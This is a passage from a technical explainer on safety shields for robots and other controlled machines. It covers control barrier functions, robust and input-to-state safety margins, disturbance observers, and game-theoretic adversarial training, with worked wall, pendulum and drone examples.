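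This result is stronger evidence for the repair than for the guarantee. Even in theory, the guarantee covers only one step at a time, because a large enough disturbance could arrive at any step. To save time, Li and Bastani also computed the boxes once, from a single starting state, and estimated the backup set by sampling, which they acknowledge breaks the proof. By their own formula, their 1,500 sampled paths would support an ε no lower than about 16% at each time step. They argue that the backup is much safer than this in practice because it plans cautiously. If the scenarios and seeds amount to 150 runs per task, the absence of failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2%.

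*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a newer version that does not require engineers to know the dynamics. The shield learns them from data, using a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, so the tube along the backup path widens where data are scarce. If the shield runs at every step, the extra computation takes up most of the training time. Other researchers train the backup itself against a simulated adversary, without addressing the form of the tube.

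### Shields written as small programs

All these shields simulate the backup while the machine runs. An alternative is to do the work beforehand and give the machine a short program that needs only one predicted step. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, did this for neural networks. For a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright, one of their backup controllers is a single line, in which η is the angle and ω the rate of rotation:

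command = −12.05η − 5.87ω

The program also contains a polynomial E of the state. A solver must find an E that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or less in every starting state, and never increases while the backup is in control. The region E ≤ 0 is then a safe set. At each step the shield predicts where the network's command would lead and substitutes the backup command if E would be positive there. When one formula cannot be proved safe from every starting state, the method adds another for the remaining states. A pendulum restricted to 23 degrees needed three formulas. The conditions can also allow for a bounded disturbance, such as the curvature of the road in a lane-keeping task.

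Zhu and colleagues tested 15 simulated systems with between 2 and 18 variables, running each 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. The networks failed at least once on eight of the systems without a shield, and never failed with one. On most systems the shield rarely intervened. On the restricted pendulum, which had failed in 60 runs without a shield, it intervened 65 times in five million steps. On the most complex system, an oscillator with a filter, it intervened 93,703 times, or in about 2% of steps. The networks were still useful because the backup program alone took longer to settle every system, and nearly three times as long for the cart and pole.

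They then changed the environment after training the networks:

| Change | Unshielded failures in 1,000 runs | Time to build a new shield | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart's pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 8 |
| Pendulum 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 |
| Pendulum 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 |
| New obstacle beside the car's path | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 |

The new shields prevented these failures, and building one took much less time than training a new network, which took at least 1,500 seconds. However, Zhu and colleagues knew what had changed and built each shield for the new conditions. The results therefore show that engineers can repair a shield quickly after a known change, but not that an existing shield would still work after an unknown one. A proof that assumes the old mass no longer holds once the pendulum gets heavier, unless the disturbance bound already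 covers the difference.

Polynomials take time to evaluate, and Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, replaced them with something simpler. Their tool, Aegis, produces a linear backup controller and a threshold. If the network's command differs from the backup's by more than the threshold, the shield sends the backup's. For one pendulum the whole shield is

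backup = −1.91η + 0.99ω; use it if |command − backup| > 0.22

On eight simulated systems, the networks alone broke a safety rule in an average of 79 out of 1,000 runs, but in none when shielded by either Aegis or the method of Zhu and colleagues. Aegis intervened an average of 313 times over the 1,000 runs, compared with 473 for the other method, and added less than half as much computing time. Shi and colleagues left Li and Bastani's robust shield out of the comparison, saying that it occasionally lets unsafe commands through.

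The simplification weakens the proof, though. Aegis uses a linear approximation of the dynamics to verify that the backup controller is safe when it acts alone, but it doesn't check where an accepted command will lead. It chooses the threshold by searching over simulated runs for a value that keeps both violations and needless interventions low, so the evidence that the network and backup are safe together comes from those simulations. In Shi and colleagues' own experiments, choosing thresholds at random with the same verified backups raised violations to 117 in 1,000 runs, more than with no shield at all.

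Aegis also requires the safe region to be convex, so a straight line between any two safe states must stay inside it. Simple limits on speed or angle meet this requirement, but an obstacle in the middle of the region violates it. Shi and colleagues report no tests in which the environment changed after training. Such a change could invalidate both the linear approximation that the backup relies on and the simulations used to set the threshold.

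## Bounding the disturbance and keeping a margin

A switching shield does not act until the task controller has used up the whole margin. A shield built on a control barrier function intervenes gradually, limiting how fast the machine may approach the edge of its safe set and tightening that limit as the machine gets closer. The correction is smooth, takes little computation and comes with a short proof. Designers can also write an allowance for disturbances directly into the rule. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the method with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

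### The barrier condition

Suppose a robot drives straight at a virtual wall, a line on the floor that it must not cross. Let h be its distance from the line in metres, negative on the far side, and let u be the commanded velocity, positive when the robot moves away. With no disturbance, dh/dt = u. The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

α is a positive constant, set to 2 per second in this example. The robot may approach at up to 4 metres per second from 2 metres away, at 1 metre per second from half a metre, and not at all once it reaches the wall.

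The proof takes three lines. The product e^(αt)·h changes at the rate e^(αt)·(dh/dt + αh), and the condition makes the bracket zero or more. The product therefore never falls below its starting value, h(0), which gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

If the robot starts on the permitted side, the right-hand side is never negative, so neither is h.

A larger α lets the robot slow down later, but the computer's sampling rate limits how large α can be. If the computer holds each command for T seconds, a robot at the limit of the condition moves from h to (1 − αT)·h in one step. With α = 20 and T = 0.1, it would move from 5 centimetres in front of the wall to 5 centimetres behind it.

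For most machines, engineers use a model in which the command enters linearly, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The barrier condition then takes the form a·u ≥ b, where the shield computes a and b from the current state. At each step it solves a quadratic program, which means minimising a squared distance under linear constraints:

choose the u in U that minimises |u − u_task|², subject to a·u ≥ b

Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, gives the solution for a single constraint without actuator limits. If u_task satisfies the constraint, the shield sends it unchanged. Otherwise it sends

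u = u_task + a·(b − a·u_task)/|a|²

At the wall, this means sending the larger of u_task and −2h. If the task controller keeps commanding 1 metre per second towards the wall, the shield changes nothing until the robot is half a metre away. For a drone near a round pillar, the vector a points directly away from the pillar's centre, so the correction does not change the sideways part of the command. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) gave conditions under which the solution varies continuously with the state. This continuity rules out the flipping that occurs in switching shields.

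A function h is a control barrier function only if, in every safe state, some permitted command satisfies the condition. Distance to the wall qualifies here because the robot can always command zero velocity, but it would not qualify for a robot with momentum.

### When the command acts through a higher derivative

Motors produce forces, so the command usually sets an acceleration. It then affects dh/dt only after a delay and appears directly in the second derivative of h. A high-order control barrier function applies the same argument twice. The designer defines

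ψ = dh/dt + α₁h

and requires dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ. If ψ starts non-negative, it stays so, which means that dh/dt ≥ −α₁h, and this in turn keeps h non-negative. Written out, the requirement on the command is

d²h/dt² + (α₁ + α₂)·dh/dt + α₁α₂·h ≥ 0

With both constants equal to 2, a robot at distance h from the wall and approaching it at speed v must accelerate away from it at a rate of at least 4v − 4h. The guarantee also requires v ≤ 2h at the start. A robot that starts one metre from the wall and approaches at 3 metres per second violates this condition, so the proof does not cover it even though it has not reached the wall.

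A drone shield can need four derivatives of position, because motor torques change the rate of rotation, which changes the tilt, which changes the acceleration, which must be integrated twice to give position. Many drone shields avoid this by correcting the position reference and leaving a separate controller to produce the tilt. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026) argue that the tilt may then not match what the shield assumed, so they correct the torques directly.

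Rahmadiansah tested a second-order barrier on a simulated drone whose planned path ran through obstacles. Without the shield, the drone violated the required clearance by about 1.5 metres. With it, the drone stayed on the safe side of the boundary, but came within a millimetre of it. The simulation did not include wind, and a drone flying that close to the limit has no margin for it.

### When no command satisfies the condition

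Suppose the robot can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared and is one metre from the wall, approaching at 2 metres per second. Both starting requirements hold, but the barrier condition requires braking at 4 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 4 metres per second squared. The quadratic program therefore has no solution, although full braking would stop the robot in 2²/(2 × 3), or 0.67 metres.

When the program has no solution, the software's response can determine whether the machine crashes. In *LBA-CBF*, AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone in changing wind and passed on the task controller's command in such cases. All the collisions they observed with three adaptive shields came after the program had failed in this way. For the robot at the wall, full braking would be the better fallback.

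A more thorough remedy is to build the actuator limit into h. If h is the distance that would be left after full braking,

h = distance − v²/(2 × 3),

then full braking keeps h constant, and some permitted command always satisfies the condition. In the example h is 0.33 metres, so the robot is still safe by this measure. For linear systems, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive tests that show in advance where the program always has a solution. They also identify conflicts that no choice of the last constant in the chain (α₂ above) can remove. Disturbances make these conflicts more likely, because some of the braking has to work against them.

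### What a steady push does

Now return to the robot with a velocity command, and let a sloping floor push it towards the wall at 0.3 metres per second. The motion becomes dh/dt = u + d with d = −0.3, but the plain shield still permits u = −2h. The robot then follows

dh/dt = −2h − 0.3

and comes to rest where the right-hand side is zero, at h = −0.15. It crosses the line about 0.7 seconds after the shield starts correcting and settles 15 centimetres beyond it. It goes no further because h is negative there, so the condition requires a positive u. At 15 centimetres past the line, the shield commands 0.3 metres per second backwards, which exactly balances the push.

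The direct remedy is to subtract the worst effect of the disturbance from the predicted rate of change. If d can be as low as −0.3, the robust condition is

u − 0.3 ≥ −2h

and the robot facing the full push now follows dh/dt = −2h, which keeps it out. In general, a robust control barrier function requires that in every safe state some permitted command satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh for every disturbance in D. If a disturbance of size at most δ adds to the command, its worst effect is |a|·δ, and the shield raises b by that amount.

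The table shows where the robot settles if the task controller keeps driving it at the wall. The position is always (d + margin)/α.

| Steady disturbance | Plain shield | Shield with a margin of 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s towards the wall | 0.25 m past | 0.10 m past |
| 0.3 m/s towards the wall | 0.15 m past | at the wall |
| None | at the wall | 0.15 m short |
| 0.3 m/s away from the wall | 0.15 m short | 0.30 m short |

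The disturbance in the first row exceeds the bound, so the guarantee fails, though only by 10 centimetres. The last two rows show that the margin keeps the robot from using 15 centimetres of floor even when nothing is pushing it.

### How far past the wall

Input-to-state safety is a guarantee that the violation stays within a limit that grows with the disturbance and vanishes without it. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, developed it for barrier functions because engineers were already adding buffers to their shields without a theory of how large those buffers should be. For the wall, let δ be the largest size of the disturbance and define η = h + δ/α. Under the plain shield,

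dη/dt = dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ = −αη

This is the barrier condition again, with η in place of h. So η stays non-negative, and h never falls below −δ/α, which is −0.15 metres for a disturbance of 0.3.

A designer who knows δ can therefore draw the line 15 centimetres closer to the robot. The condition becomes u ≥ −2(h − 0.15), which is the robust condition in another form. The two approaches give the same shield in this example, but with input-to-state safety the designer can also work out what happens when the disturbance is larger than planned. Raising α from 2 to 10 would cut the violation to 3 centimetres, but it would make the commands more abrupt and require faster sampling.

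The plain barrier condition doesn't always limit the damage in this way. Kolathaya and Ames consider the system dx/dt = −x + x²u, where x must not exceed 2. Sending u = 0 satisfies the barrier condition, since x then decays. But if a disturbance adds 1 to the command when x is 2, x starts to rise and grows without limit, because the disturbance's effect increases with x². Their remedy is to strengthen the constraint where the command, and hence the disturbance, has the most effect on h:

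a·u ≥ b + |a|²/ε

where ε is a positive constant. A disturbance of size δ can reduce the left-hand side by at most |a|δ. Completing the square shows that

|a|²/ε − |a|δ ≥ −εδ²/4

so h never falls below −εδ²/(4α). With ε = 1 and α = 1, a disturbance of 1 can take x at most 0.25 past its limit. The shield does not need to know δ, which appears only in the statement of how large the violation can be. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, apply the same theory to the joint motions of a humanoid.

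### Margins that fade away from the edge

A small constant ε keeps the violation small, but it also restricts the machine when it is nowhere near danger. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lets ε grow with h, for example as ε₀·e^(λh), so that the margin is largest at the edge of the safe set and fades inside it. If the robot's margin is 0.3 metres per second at the wall and shrinks by the factor e^(−20h) away from it, the robot still withstands the full push. With no push, it stops 5 centimetres short of the wall instead of 15.

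They tested this in a detailed simulation of a heavy truck following a car that brakes from 15 metres per second to a standstill. Delays in the engine, gearbox and brakes acted as the disturbance. With no margin, the truck avoided a crash but came closer than the required gap. A constant ε of 2.5 still gave too small a margin. With ε at 1.5, the truck kept the required gap, but at constant speed it stayed so far back that other drivers would probably have cut in. The tunable version kept the required gap during braking without leaving a long gap while cruising.

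### Estimating the disturbance and cancelling it

Even a fading margin assumes the worst near the edge. A disturbance observer reduces that assumption by comparing how the machine moves with how the model predicts it should move. For the robot at the wall, the observer keeps a predicted distance p and an estimate e of the disturbance:

dp/dt = u + e, with e = k·(h − p)

If the robot ends up closer to the wall than predicted, e turns negative. Differentiating gives de/dt = k·(d − e), so the estimate moves towards the true disturbance at a rate set by the gain k. The shield then enforces

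u + e ≥ −2h + σ

where σ is a small margin for what the estimate still gets wrong.

Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, prove a bound on that error. The initial error decays exponentially at rate k, and if the disturbance changes by at most r per second, the lasting error is at most r/k. Suppose the push on the robot changes by at most 0.5 metres per second each second and k is 10. Then σ can be 0.05 instead of 0.3, and the robot stops 2.5 centimetres from the wall instead of 15.

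The proof also requires the estimate to converge faster than the robot may approach the edge, so k must exceed α. If the initial error is 0.3, the robot must start at least 3 centimetres from the wall to leave room while the estimate converges. A push that begins instantly breaks the assumption about r. If such a push hits a robot resting at the wall with σ = 0, the robot drifts about 2 centimetres past the wall before the observer brings it back.

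Alan and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated truck on a road whose slope swings between 10 degrees uphill and downhill every 20 seconds. A shield that ignored the slope broke the required gap. One with an observer and a small σ also broke it when the truck started at the edge of the safe set, but not when it started far enough inside. A worst-case margin was safe but kept the truck much further back. Alan and colleagues warn that raising k does not always help, because a high gain can make the system unstable if the actuators respond with a delay that the model leaves out.

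Earlier that year, Wang and Xu proposed a similar design in *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2022), also to avoid the conservatism of worst-case methods.

### The robot-arm test

*Unified Disturbance Aware Safe Kinematic Control for Closed-Architecture Robots* demonstrates the wall example on a PUMA 500 robot arm. As is common in commercial robots, the arm has an inner motor controller that the shield cannot change. The shield sends it joint velocities a thousand times a second. The shield's model deliberately leaves out gravity and friction, so the observer has to treat them and any outside force as one combined disturbance. The barrier is second-order, with a virtual wall 10 centimetres to one side of the arm's zero position.

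With the constant 6-volt disturbance on the waist motor, the arm's tip crossed the wall under the plain shield but not under the compensated one. The task controller also had an observer, and it followed its path in both cases when the arm was well away from the wall. At the wall, however, the plain shield replaced that controller's command with one calculated from a model that left out the disturbance. A second test, with a virtual floor and gravity as the disturbance, had the same outcome.

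A constant voltage is an easy case, because an observer's lasting error depends on how fast the disturbance changes. In more revealing tests, with payloads of 1 to 2 kilograms, the plain shield kept the tip at least 5.9 millimetres from the side wall, but the distance varied with the payload. Cancelling the estimated disturbance made the motion consistent across payloads, but the tip crossed the wall by 0.4 millimetres. Adding a margin for the estimation error kept the tip at least 26 millimetres away. An earlier observer design, which estimates the disturbance's effect on h instead of the disturbance itself, needed 57 millimetres.

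These results support compensation only when it is combined with an error margin. The researchers set the margin from the fastest changes in their experimental data, so it covers disturbances like those they had recorded.

### Who supplies the bound, and how much caution it costs

Every guarantee so far depends on a chosen bound on the size of the disturbance, its rate of change, or the error of an estimate. The proof does not apply if the bound is too small, but a bound that is too large may leave the machine safe but unable to do its job.

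AL-Sunni and colleagues' simulation shows how bad the second outcome can be. Their drone had to descend through five gates while the wind reversed direction three times and an unknown payload added 30% to its mass. Each shield flew from the same 26 starting points:

| Shield | Safe | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with a fixed model | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-case margin | 100% | 0% | 0% |
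| Disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Adaptive estimate with a robust margin | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| Bank of candidate models | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The worst-case shield was safe only because the drone climbed out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and never came back. The observer reacted to the wind, but it treated the payload only as an extra force and did not account for a heavier drone responding less to the same thrust. The comparison therefore favours the last method, whose models included the payload.

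That method, introduced in the paper, compares 11,341 models of wind, drag and payload with the drone's motion over the previous tenth of a second. It then enforces the barrier condition for the model that fits best, or for every model within a chosen tolerance of the best. Widening the tolerance moves the shield towards a worst-case design, and in a further set of runs it raised the median closest approach to an obstacle from 17 to 27 centimetres. When a real palm-sized drone flew past an obstacle in the wind of a fan, it crossed the boundary in six of eight flights with a fixed-model shield and in none with the adaptive one. Someone still has to choose the range of models, and the proof holds only if at least one retained model does not overestimate how safe the drone is.

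Another approach is to estimate the bound while the machine runs. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network in flight to predict the disturbance and sets the margin from the network's recent errors. In one simulation, a robot's target path ran inside a spherical obstacle, and the disturbance alternately pulled the robot in and pushed it out. A worst-case barrier kept the robot an average of 1.59 metres from the surface, while the learned version kept it 0.36 metres away with no violations in ten trials. With a hand-tuned adaptive barrier, the robot stayed even closer but spent 42.5% of the time inside the obstacle.

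The learned margin was set to cover the true error only 60% of the time, because a higher setting made the robot too cautious at first, so its safety guarantee is only probabilistic. When Pan and colleagues used a stricter margin derived from their theorem, the average distance rose to 2.62 metres, which was further than with the worst-case barrier. In this test, learning therefore reduced caution only with the 60% margin. Other designers impose the barrier condition on the expected value of h, which also gives a probabilistic guarantee.

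### Finding a barrier function

A barrier function is easy to find for the wall, because distance works as h. It is harder to find for a machine with momentum, limited actuators and many joints, because h has to account for all of them at once. Oh and colleagues add that most robust barrier functions need an explicit model in which the command enters linearly, and protect only part of the maximal robust safe set. A shield that uses one may therefore refuse safe commands.

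Engineers often already have a control invariant set for industrial systems with linear models. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) turns any convex set of this kind into a barrier by calculating how far the set must shrink or grow for its edge to pass through the current state. One parameter determines how early the shield intervenes. The guarantee holds under bounded disturbances and covers recovery after the state has left the set.

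*ORN-CBF* (2025) describes a neural network that produces a barrier function from sensor observations, for robots in unfamiliar surroundings. The network was trained only on synthetic data. On a small ground robot, it ran on board 200 times a second and outperformed the other shields tested. It also worked on a small drone with four laser distance sensors. However, a learned function may satisfy the barrier condition only approximately, so the proof needs a separate check of the network.

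The backup simulation in Guardrails is a third option because it yields a control invariant set without a formula for h. Oh and colleagues prove that the value of a game against the disturbance is a barrier function that covers the whole maximal robust safe set.

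## Treating the disturbance as an opponent

A margin for the worst disturbance protects only the set that the designer's barrier function describes, and that set is often much smaller than it needs to be. Game theory offers a way to compute the largest set that can be protected. The designer imagines an opponent who tries to make the machine fail and can choose any disturbance within the bound D. A control strategy that keeps the machine safe against the best such opponent also keeps it safe against every other disturbance in D, because the opponent could have chosen any of them. The designer therefore doesn't need to know how likely each disturbance is.

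Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, defend this standard by comparing it with other engineering. A lift rated for 300 kilograms has to carry every load up to 300 kilograms, and nobody would certify it if it could carry only 95% of them. They also argue that worst-case design need not be too cautious, because "worst case" means the worst case within D, and the people who set D decide how cautious the machine will be.

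When the disturbance has many components, random testing is a poor substitute for an opponent that searches for combinations that cause failure. If a robot falls only when each of six components is in the worst tenth of its range, a random draw has a one-in-a-million chance of making it fall.

### The safety game

Let g(x) be the margin function, negative exactly when the machine has failed. At each step the controller picks a command u, the opponent sees it and picks a disturbance d, and the machine moves to f(x, u, d). The controller wants the smallest margin that ever occurs to be as large as possible, and the opponent wants it to be as small as possible. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that occurs from x onwards if both play perfectly. It satisfies the Isaacs equation, named after the mathematician Rufus Isaacs:

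V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u in U of min over d in D of V(f(x, u, d)) }

The braces contain the current margin and the best value the controller can secure at the next step. We take the smaller of the two because a later recovery doesn't undo a failure.

A computer can solve the equation by setting V equal to g everywhere, calculating the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the new values until they stop changing. After n passes, V accounts for the next n steps. The starting point matters because the equation can have several solutions, and starting from g leads to the largest, which is the true value. For example, if g never falls below −10, then V = −10 everywhere also satisfies the equation, although every state would then count as lost.

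The states with V ≥ 0 form the maximal robust safe set. If V(x) ≥ 0, then g(x) ≥ 0, so the machine has not failed yet. Some command also keeps V at or above its present value whatever the opponent does, so the controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely by choosing such a command at every step. If V(x) < 0, the opponent can answer any control strategy with disturbances that eventually push the margin below zero.

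The order "max, then min" gives the opponent the last move. Suppose a robot can step left or right and falls if a shove comes from the side it has chosen. It always falls if the opponent sees the step before shoving, but it could escape if it saw the shove first. Model errors can respond to commands, although wind doesn't. A worn motor may fall further short when the controller commands more torque. Giving the opponent the last move covers such cases and makes V conservative. The order makes no difference if the command and the disturbance simply add, as they do in the next example.

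### A pendulum with a limited motor

Oh and colleagues study a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. At an angle θ from the vertical, its angular acceleration is

10 sin θ + u/2 + (F/2) cos θ

where the command u lies between −20 and 20 and the disturbance F between −2 and 2. The pendulum fails if it tilts more than 60 degrees either way.

Suppose it swings through the upright position at ω radians per second. The controller's best reply is to brake fully, which contributes −10 to the acceleration. The opponent's best reply is to hold F at 2, which contributes cos θ. The pendulum just stops at 60 degrees (π/3 radians) if

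ω²/2 = ∫ from 0 to π/3 of (10 − 10 sin θ − cos θ) dθ = 10π/3 − 5 − 0.866 ≈ 4.61

This gives ω = 3.04 radians per second. Without the disturbance, the 0.866 term disappears and the limit rises to 3.31. At 60 degrees the motor can still overcome gravity and the disturbance, with 0.84 radians per second squared to spare, so the pendulum swings back.

For comparison, Oh and colleagues designed a barrier function by hand:

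h = cos θ − 1/2 − 0.516 ω²

The table shows the highest speed, in radians per second, at which the pendulum may be moving away from upright:

| Angle | Limit with no disturbance | Limit with the worst disturbance | Limit set by the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.31 | 3.04 | 0.98 |
| 30° | 1.78 | 1.56 | 0.84 |
| 45° | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Most of the lost speed comes from the formula, and little comes from the disturbance itself. The coefficient 0.516 is equivalent to assuming that the motor can never brake harder than 0.84, its worst-case braking at 60 degrees. Near upright, it can brake at 9 even against the worst disturbance. A second barrier, from an earlier study, allows only 0.5 radians per second at upright and excludes every angle beyond about 17 degrees. It also doesn't account for the motor's limit, so it isn't strictly valid here.

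Oh and colleagues solved the Isaacs equation on a grid to find the maximal robust safe set, then compared it with a set learned by a neural network. The learned set nearly filled the maximal set and was much larger than either barrier's set. They then started 20 runs near the edge of each shield's set, with a disturbance calculated to be the worst for that shield. None of the runs failed. The larger set therefore did not reduce safety in this test, but the invalid barrier had no failures either, so the test did not separate valid shields from invalid ones.

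### From grids to trained opponents

A grid works for the pendulum, which has only two state variables. With six variables and 100 divisions of each, storing V takes about four terabytes, and on every pass the computer has to try combinations of commands and disturbances in every cell. Grid methods are therefore limited to five or six variables. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an accurate model of a drone needs 12 state variables, and one of a legged robot needs 30 to 50.

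Adversarial reinforcement learning replaces the grid with neural networks that learn from simulated games. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) trains a controller, an opponent and a critic together. The critic Q(x, u, d) estimates the value of the game when the controller chooses command u and the opponent chooses disturbance d in state x. The controller learns to choose commands that make Q large, while the opponent learns to choose disturbances that make it small.

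The computer plays many games in a simulator and stores every step. In the version that Oh and colleagues use, it then adjusts the critic towards the target

(1 − γ) g(x′) + γ min{ g(x′), Q(x′, u′, d′) }

where x′ is the next state and u′ and d′ are the moves that the two networks would make there. This is a form of the Isaacs equation in which the networks' moves stand in for the exact maximum and minimum. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, which rules out false solutions such as the constant −10. The method needs no equations of motion, only a simulator that returns the next state.

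Each player may learn to beat only the latest version of the other. To counter this, ISAACS plays saved controllers against saved opponents and keeps a leaderboard of the best. The two players can still keep adapting to each other without either improving.

*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with two changes. The opponent learns faster than the controller, so the controller always faces something close to the best reply to its current strategy. The critic's updates also account for how both players will react to them. This second change made each update take between 1.8 and 5.5 times as much computation, depending on the learning algorithm. On a simulated pendulum, the resulting controller did better than two controllers trained by simpler methods, against opponents trained by each of the three methods.

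*MAGICS* also proves that training converges if it starts close enough to a local equilibrium. At such a point, the opponent cannot gain from a small change, and neither can the controller once the opponent has responded. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the method to a game between robots, with the opponent representing a rival robot. The game has 62 observed quantities and 12 command variables, which makes it far too large to solve on a grid.

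### Using the result while the machine runs

Nguyen and colleagues' gameplay filter plays out an imagined match before it accepts a command:

1. It starts a simulator from the current state and applies the proposed command for one step.
2. It lets the trained controller take over, with the trained opponent attacking throughout.
3. It accepts the command if the simulated machine reaches a known safe set, such as a stable stance, within H steps and without failing. Otherwise it sends the trained controller's command.

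This method uses Bastani's switching rule with a learned backup controller and a simulation that treats the disturbance as an opponent. It simulates one path instead of computing the whole tube of possible paths, since a controller that stays safe against the worst opponent would stay safe against any other.

The match must end in the safe set because a machine that has not failed by the end may still be about to fail. Under this requirement, a shorter match makes the shield more cautious because fewer paths reach the safe set in time. If the shield checked only for failures, a shorter match would make it less cautious. When simulating a match takes longer than one control step, the shield makes a single decision for several steps.

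Oh and colleagues use the critic itself as a constraint. Their shield, which they call a robust Q-CBF, sends the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

min over d in D of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

The function β sets the minimum value allowed after one step, based on the present value. If β(V) = 0.9V and the present value is 0.2, the command must keep the next value at or above 0.18 under the worst disturbance. This is the discrete-time barrier condition, with V as the barrier function. Some command always meets it inside the maximal robust safe set, because the best command keeps the value at or above V(x), which is at least 0.9V(x). Checking the constraint requires no equations of motion, and the gradual correction avoids abrupt switching.

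Finding the worst disturbance d for every candidate command would take too long on a running machine. Oh and colleagues therefore train another opponent, which takes the state and the command as input and returns a disturbance immediately. They train it against controllers saved from many separate runs, because the shield may evaluate commands that the original opponent never encountered.

### Limiting the opponent's total effort

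In the Isaacs equation, the opponent can push at full strength indefinitely. Real shoves are often strong but brief, and a bound large enough to include them can make the problem unsolvable. Suppose the robot at the wall can move at 1 metre per second, and an occasional shove moves it at 3 metres per second for a tenth of a second. Each shove moves the robot only about 30 centimetres. But if D allows 3 metres per second at all times, the opponent can drive the robot into the wall from any distance, so the maximal robust safe set is empty.

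So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, limit the opponent's total effort instead. They define J(x) as the least effort that makes the machine fail while a fixed backup controller is in charge:

J(x) = the smallest ∫ ℓ(d) dt over all disturbances that cause failure

where ℓ(d) is the cost of a disturbance per second, for example its size. If J(x) is at least E when the backup takes over, no disturbance with a total effort below E can cause a failure. A disturbance that did so would have cost less than the least possible cost, which is a contradiction.

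If the backup for the robot at the wall commands zero velocity, J is the distance to the wall, because the pushes have to add up to that distance for the robot to hit it. With a budget E of half a metre, the backup takes control half a metre from the wall, and one shove leaves the robot 20 centimetres from it. A second shove would exceed the budget, as would a steady push of only 0.1 metres per second after five seconds. A backup that retreated from the wall could resist the steady push, and So and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the backup.

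J also gives a different measure of how close the machine is to failure. A car that has just passed an obstacle and is driving away is still near it, but only a large disturbance could turn the car round and make it crash. A shield that scores states by distance rates this position as risky, while one based on J rates it as safe and lets the car pass close by.

To train the backup, So and colleagues first train an opponent to cause failure with as little effort as possible. They then train the backup to avoid states where the opponent can cause failure with little effort. One round of this training was enough in their experiments, and they then retrained the opponent against the final backup. They compared the resulting shield with several others, including one trained like ISAACS against disturbances with a fixed bound. They ran each setting of the other shields 200 times.

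In one simulation, a car had to steer past an obstacle despite noise in its steering. Among settings that were safe in at least 95% of runs, LEAP-CBF reached the goal fastest as the noise grew. In a second simulation, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second crossed a crowd of five agents that moved at 0.9 metres per second and sometimes swerved towards it. With the fixed-bound shield, the robot was unsafe when the bound was small and made little progress when it was large. LEAP-CBF gave a better balance between safety and the number of crossings completed than any fixed bound tested.

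The crowd test favours a method that budgets for effort, because the swerves are brief. A third simulation is more persuasive because its disturbance was persistent. Six agents had to swap places while their actuators responded late, a delay absent from training. LEAP-CBF performed best as the delay increased, while the fixed-bound shield kept up at moderate delays and then deteriorated sharply. However, the guarantee applies to the exact J, and So and colleagues do not claim it for the learned version.

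### Opponents inside learned world models

Some disturbances are hard to express as a bounded force. When a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the result depends on how oily the spatula is, but a world model learned from camera images has no variable for oil. The camera-based shield of Nakamura and colleagues evaluates a command by the average outcome its world model predicts, so it can miss an unusually bad one.

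In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) use a world model that predicts a probability distribution over the next compressed state, and let an opponent shift this distribution towards failure. To keep the result plausible, they limit how much the shifted distribution can differ from the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also require the predicted states to resemble those in the training data.

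Seo and Bajcsy set both limits with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recordings held back from training. In their first experiment, they set each limit so that about 99% of these recordings never exceeded it. A new run of the same kind then has at least a 99% chance of staying within that limit.

That experiment used a simulated car, seen only through images, that had to avoid an obstacle. In one version its steering sometimes reversed, and in the other it drifted off course. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third, while the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied. These are the failure rates with three shields that used the same world model:

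| Task | Average prediction | Worst of several sampled predictions | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with reversing steering | 11.4% | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| Car that drifts | 21.8% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Sliding block | 54% | 50% | 19% |

Sampling worked fairly well for the car but hardly helped with the block, where more things can go wrong and a few samples are likely to miss the worst of them. The trained opponent also raised the arm's task completion rate to 73%, from 44% without a shield. On a real arm serving fried eggs, the method reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

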